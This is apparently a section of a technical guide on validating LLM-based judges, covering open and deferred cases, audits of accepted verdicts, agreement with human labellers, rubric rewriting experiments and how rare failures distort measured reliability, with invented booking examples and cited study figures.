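Skipping also makes scores depend on how often a judge abstains. On the CHARM-100 criterion about specific advice, Gemini 3 Flash chose "not applicable" 16 times, but only 6 of those choices matched the reference labels, which used it 9 times. SKIP therefore left the criterion out of the scores for 10 conversations where it should have counted. A different judge might have skipped it in different conversations, so the two judges' scores would be based on different criteria.

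Must-pass criteria need a simpler rule. If none of them has failed but at least one is open, the whole run stays open.

### Reporting results with open cases

The same choice arises for a whole benchmark. The *Scoring Policy* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, counts an answer as incorrect if the tested model gives it in the wrong format. If Inspect can't extract a grade from the grader model's output, it leaves the case unscored and excludes it from the accuracy calculation.

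In the policy's example, four cases produce one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable grade. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 = 0.5. The accuracy on all four cases could be from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the two missing verdicts.

Inspect records how many cases it scored and how many it didn't, but these counts can miss unscored runs when it runs each case more than once. By default, a case with one correct run and one unscored run gets a score of 1.0 and counts as fully scored. The missing verdict appears only in the scores for the individual runs, so a developer has to count unscored runs there to find the true coverage.

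An invented batch of 1,000 bookings shows how much open cases can affect the results. The judge passes 630, fails 210 and defers 160. Reviewers have so far settled 100 of the deferred bookings, passing 40 and failing 60.

| What to report (invented batch) | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 840 / 1,000 | 84% |
| Pass rate among the judge's own verdicts | 630 / 840 | 75% |
| Pass rate among reviewed deferrals | 40 / 100 | 40% |
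| Cases still open | 160 − 100 | 60 |
| Lowest possible pass rate | (630 + 40) / 1,000 | 67% |
| Highest possible pass rate | (630 + 40 + 60) / 1,000 | 73% |

The judge's own verdicts give a pass rate of 75%, which is outside the possible range for the whole batch. The judge deferred many bookings that turned out to be bad, so leaving out the deferred cases makes the agent look better than it is. If the reviewers had picked the 100 bookings at random, a reasonable estimate for the 60 open ones would be 24 passes, which would make the overall pass rate 69.4%.

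The developer should also report deferrals by cause. Cases a reviewer marked "cannot be settled" should stay in the range permanently, because moving them to "fail" or dropping them would repeat the problems above.

These bounds assume that every verdict so far is correct. They account for open cases but not for errors among the 840 bookings that the judge decided.

### Checking verdicts that the judge did not defer

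Reviewers who see only deferred cases never see the judge's confident errors. For example, a judge that wrongly passes every booking with an unlisted seat charge might send none of them to review, and the reviewers' results would not show the problem.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend human review when several judges disagree, but this misses errors that the judges share. Similarly, in the *WhoSaidIt* system, an expert who reviews only disagreements between the person and the model won't see examples that both overlooked.

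More agreement among judges doesn't mean fewer such errors remain. The rewritten criteria in *Agreement Without Alignment* brought five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, closer to one another on news summaries but no closer to human experts. A system that deferred cases whenever the judges disagreed would probably have deferred fewer summaries after the rewrite without grading the summaries any better. The developer might have mistaken the higher coverage for progress.

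People therefore also need to label a random sample of the verdicts that the system accepted. Suppose they check 100 of the 840 verdicts in the invented batch. The sample contains 75 passes and 25 fails, and they find that four of the passes and one of the fails are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, and the 95% upper confidence bound is about 10%.

The developer can also use the sample to correct the pass rate. About 71/75 of the judge's 630 passes and 1/25 of its 210 fails should be passes, which makes about 605 passes instead of 630. After adding the reviewed and open cases, the estimated range is about 64–70% instead of 67–73%. A sample of 100 leaves considerable uncertainty about both figures, but without it the developer would have had no reason to question the original range.

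The reviewers should label this sample before they see the judge's verdicts. In the Universal Verifier study, people disagreed with the judge on 21% of the runs when they judged first and on 9% after they had seen its output. An audit that shows reviewers the verdicts first may therefore report far fewer errors than an independent one. Mixing the sample into the ordinary review queue, without marking which cases the judge deferred, would also keep reviewers from assuming that the sampled cases are easy.

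If false passes are the main concern, the developer can sample more of the judge's passes than its fails. To calculate the overall error rate, the developer must then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all accepted verdicts. In the invented batch, 75% of accepted verdicts are passes, so the error rate among passes should get a 75% weight, even if reviewers checked equal numbers of passes and fails.

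## Testing the whole design against human labels

An audit of accepted verdicts shows how often a judge is wrong, but the developer also needs to know why, ideally before the judge goes into use. Finding out requires a test in which people and the judge grade the same cases and the developer investigates every disagreement.

### Labelling the same cases as the judge

The developer draws a random sample of real cases and sets part of it aside for a final test. Cases that share material should stay in the same part. *Agreement Without Alignment*, for example, kept all summaries of a news article together, so no article in the final test had influenced the rubric. In the invented booking example, repeated runs of the same request should stay together.

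Two people then label the remaining cases separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They use the judge's rubric and evidence package, and they may also answer "needs review". *SLR-Eval*, the benchmark in which agents review software proposals, included a similar test. Two reviewers each decided 852 criteria for 28 agent responses. They saw only the rubric and the responses, and they didn't know which agent had written each response.

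If the human labelers could open the booking database and the judge couldn't, a disagreement between them might reflect the difference in evidence rather than in judgment. But labelers who see only the evidence given to the judge lack the same information it does, so a third person with access to the full record and the final state should check the verdicts on a small share of the cases.

Comparing the scores of models of different sizes is an easy way to find some faulty criteria before anyone starts labelling. For *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a large, a medium and a small Qwen3 model answer each question. If a smaller model scored higher than a larger one, or the scores barely differed, they suspected the rubric. An AI-assisted procedure then checked whether the fault was in the rubric or the answers, and legal experts confirmed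 every revision. The check also flags some sound rubrics, because a smaller model sometimes gives the better answer.

### Tracing each disagreement to its cause

The agreement rate shows how large the problem is, but the developer has to sort the disagreements by cause to find out what to change.

| Cause | Invented disagreement | How to recognise it | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear criterion | A fare includes a seat and costs €9 more than the basic refundable fare. One person counts the seat as a paid extra under C4, and the judge doesn't | Both verdicts follow from a reasonable reading | Add a borderline rule |
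| Missing evidence | The package lacks the fare conditions. The judge passes C2, and one person answers "needs review" | The verdicts match once everyone has the conditions | Add the conditions to the package |
| Judge error | The reply gives €231 and the database €249, but the judge passes C6 | The criterion and the evidence settle the matter, against the judge | Change the prompt, use a separate call or code, or try another model |
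| Wrong label | Both people add the €18 seat charge twice and fail C3 | The evidence supports the judge | Correct the label |

Whoever sorts the disagreements shouldn't know which verdict came from the judge. They should also recheck some cases where the people and the judge agreed. If the developer corrects labels only where the judge disagreed, every correction raises the judge's score, and errors that the judge and the people share stay in the data.

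Wrong labels can be common even in published data. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 web-agent runs that another benchmark's annotators had labelled successful, and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. Some of the other seven disagreements may be due to a stricter definition of success, which would make the cause an unclear criterion.

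An apparent judge error can also come from the output format. *Agreement Without Alignment* describes a medical criterion, tried while preparing the experiment, that a reply meets only if it asks the user no follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of a follow-up question. Haiku correctly wrote in its explanation that such a reply should fail, but marked the criterion as met. Rewording the criterion so that "met" can't be mistaken for "the fault is present" may fix this more cheaply than using a stronger model.

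The same researchers replaced one judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, because its answers kept breaking the required format. They later found that Google's batch service had not applied their format setting in any of 20 test requests, while the ordinary service had applied it in all 20. The fault was in the software, so they had not needed to replace the model.

### How human agreement limits the test

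The human labels limit how reliable a judge can be shown to be. The judges in *SLR-Eval* were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each gave three verdicts on every criterion, and the panel's verdict was the majority of the nine.

| Comparison | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers | 89.6% | 0.75 |
| A single judge verdict and a reviewer, on average | 89.9% | 0.74 |
| Panel and reviewer 1 | 92.4% | 0.80 |
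| Panel and reviewer 2 | 89.7% | 0.74 |
| Panel and both reviewers, on the 763 criteria where they agreed | 95.8% | 0.89 |

A single judge thus agreed with a reviewer about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the judge was wrong on the other 10.1% of criteria, because some of those errors were the reviewer's. A rough model separates the two. Suppose every criterion has one correct verdict, each reviewer is right with probability h, the judge is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. Then:

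agreement between reviewers = h² + (1 − h)²

agreement between judge and reviewer = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

Agreement of 0.896 between the reviewers implies a reviewer accuracy of h ≈ 0.945, and agreement of 0.899 between judge and reviewer implies a judge accuracy of a ≈ 0.95. Even a perfect judge would agree with a reviewer only about 94.5% of the time.

The panel's actual errors were less evenly spread than this model assumes. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, the panel differed from them 32 times, always by withholding credit that both reviewers had given. The published percentages imply that both reviewers gave credit on about 211 criteria, so if the reviewers were right, the panel wrongly failed about 15% of those. It passed none of the roughly 550 that both had failed. The judges' prompt ruled out credit for partial answers, and the reviewers may have been more generous.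 If so, a clearer rule on partial answers would help more than a better judge model.

Agreement is much lower on subjective tasks. For each of 100 goals in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) asked three machine-learning experts to compare two research plans, one from a model before training and one from the same model after training. The majority verdict of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 matched the experts' majority in 69.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.30.

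The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons, but all three preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of picking the trained model's plan for every goal, they would have been unanimous on about 37 (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Ties may explain part of the shortfall, but the experts seem to have agreed very little about which goals the trained model handled better. A low kappa against these labels may therefore be due as much to disagreement among the experts as to errors by the judges. The labels are still good evidence that the trained model's plans were better overall, because individual differences largely average out over 100 goals.

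The judges' agreement with the experts was even lower on the rubric items, with a kappa of about 0.15. When most experts marked an item as not satisfied, the majority of judges almost always agreed, but when most experts marked it as satisfied, the majority of judges agreed only about a third of the time. Goel and colleagues suspect that the judges were stricter about partly satisfied items. The experts usually passed an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. As with the software proposals, a rule for marking partly satisfied items might remove many disagreements.

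Human agreement can differ between questions about the same case, so the developer should measure it for each criterion. In the Universal Verifier study, annotators who had not yet seen the judge's output agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.57 on whether the agent had achieved the user's goal and 0.45 on whether it had worked well. In the booking example, people should agree almost perfectly on C1, the route and date. If they don't, the developer should fix the criterion or its evidence before adjusting the judge.

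### Clarifying a rubric without human labels

Improving a rubric using only the judges' disagreements avoids the expense of human labels. *Agreement Without Alignment*, from October 2026, tested this approach with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The judges graded news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies that already had human ratings.

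The method had three steps:

1. A model split each rubric into narrow clauses, except the medical one, which already had 34 separate criteria.
2. The five judges applied the clauses to about a fifth of the material, and software ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges disagreed.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half. It had the disputed cases and the judges' reasons, and it added examples on which all five judges had agreed, if there were any.

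For comparison, Opus also rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way. The judges then graded the rest of the material with each version. The researchers used the human ratings only to evaluate the results.

The table reports the judges' agreement with one another as Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance and works for more than two raters. It reports their combined agreement with people as Kendall's τ for summaries, macro F1 for medical conversations and a rank correlation for chat replies, so those figures can be compared only within a row.

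| Material | α: original | α: disputed clauses rewritten | α: other clauses rewritten | People: original | People: disputed clauses rewritten | People: other clauses rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat replies | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

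On the news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses clearly increased agreement between the judges, while rewriting other clauses had almost no effect. Disagreement between judges was therefore a useful sign of where they read the rubric differently. But the judges' agreement with the human experts changed by only −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021.

On the other two sets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. On all three sets, agreement with people was slightly higher after rewriting the other clauses than after rewriting the disputed ones, though these differences could be due to chance.

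This is probably because a disputed clause has more than one reasonable reading, and rewriting it means picking one. The judges' verdicts don't show which reading the human raters had in mind. In the booking example, suppose the judges disagree about whether a seat included in the fare is a paid extra. Rewriting C4 to exclude such seats would settle the disagreement, but if the designer wanted to count them, all the judges would be wrong.

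The experiment does not rule out better methods. Opus rewrote each clause only once, and it belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, so it may have favoured wording that those models interpret the same way. On the medical conversations, the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of the graded items, which would have hidden most of any improvement.

The researchers suggest using the judges' disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. Finding the unclear clauses is cheap, since the experiment's 129,770 judge requests cost about $237.

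### Changing one part at a time

Once the developer knows the causes, they should test each fix separately. If the developer adds a borderline rule and the fare conditions together and agreement rises by five points, one change may have raised it by eight and the other lowered it by three. A new rule may also change the correct verdict in some cases, so people have to relabel those cases before the next comparison.

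One researcher used such testing to raise the Universal Verifier's kappa on the 140 labelled web-agent runs from near zero to about 0.7 over three weeks and 32 experiments. The biggest gains came from reading the judge's mistakes and working out a general rule. For example, the judge had failed agents over small points, such as an unsupported remark that most courses on the learning site Coursera can be audited for free, so the researcher wrote a rule that separates minor faults from critical ones.

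Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do this work. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the program code and the general design principles but removed all of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. The agent could keep a change only if it raised kappa without raising the false-pass rate. A separate agent checked that it didn't copy test cases into the prompts. Kappa levelled off near 0.55 in about a day. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual failures and didn't find the larger changes behind the expert's biggest gains.

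When the agent started from the expert's finished version instead, it improved on the expert's best result. It tried ten changes and kept four. The most useful change gave the judge the rubric score to consider when deciding the outcome. If that score was at least 95%, the judge had to name a specific critical fault before it could fail the run.

Part of that change's apparent benefit was luck. The agent rejected its next two changes because kappa fell. It then reran the test without changing anything and got a kappa of only 0.64, so the earlier, higher result had been a poor baseline. The agent retried one of the rejected changes and kept it. With identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71.

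The agent's lead over the expert may therefore be partly random variation. The expert's 0.7 may also have been lucky, since the finished judge averaged 0.64 over three runs on the same cases. The agent's improvements were measured only on the 140 runs used for tuning, so they may not carry over to new cases. A developer should first run the unchanged judge several times, then treat any improvement smaller than the usual variation as unproven.

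The cases set aside at the start are for testing the finished design. If the developer changes the prompt after reading the errors in this final test, those cases become tuning cases, and the next final test needs new ones. Setting a confidence threshold also requires labelled cases that were not used for tuning.

### Why rare failures need many good cases

The final test also has to reflect how rare failures are in practice. Suppose 5% of bookings are faulty, and a judge flags 95% of the faulty ones and 4% of the good ones. The share of flagged bookings that are really faulty is:

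(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.56

In 2,000 bookings, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 faulty ones and 76 of the 1,900 good ones, so about 56% of its flags would be correct. On a test set that was half faulty, about 96% of its flags would be correct, which would greatly overstate how reliable they are in practice.

Good bookings are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate makes a large difference. Measuring that rate takes many good cases. The table assumes the judge still catches 95% of the faults.

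| False alarms in the test (invented) | 95% range for the true rate | Share of flags that are correct, if 5% of bookings are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 100 good cases | 1.1% to 9.9% | 33% to 82% |
| 40 of 1,000 good cases | 2.9% to 5.4% | 48% to 64% |

With only 100 good cases, the developer can't tell whether most of the judge's flags will be right or wrong.

A random sample of 1,000 bookings would contain only about 50 faulty ones. To measure how many faults the judge catches, the developer can add pairs of correct and deliberately faulty runs, and count a pair only if the judge gets both right. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores agents this way on pairs of tasks, where the agent should carry out one task and refuse the other. The developer should exclude the added pairs from any estimate of how common faults are.

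Labelling errors also distort a judge's measured miss rate more when failures are rare. If people correctly label all 100 faulty bookings but mistakenly fail 2% of the 1,900 good ones, 138 bookings will be labelled faulty. A perfect judge would flag only the 100 truly faulty ones, so it would seem to miss 28% of the faults. Having another person recheck all 138, whatever the judge's verdict, would remove most of this error and takes far less work than relabelling all 2,000 bookings.
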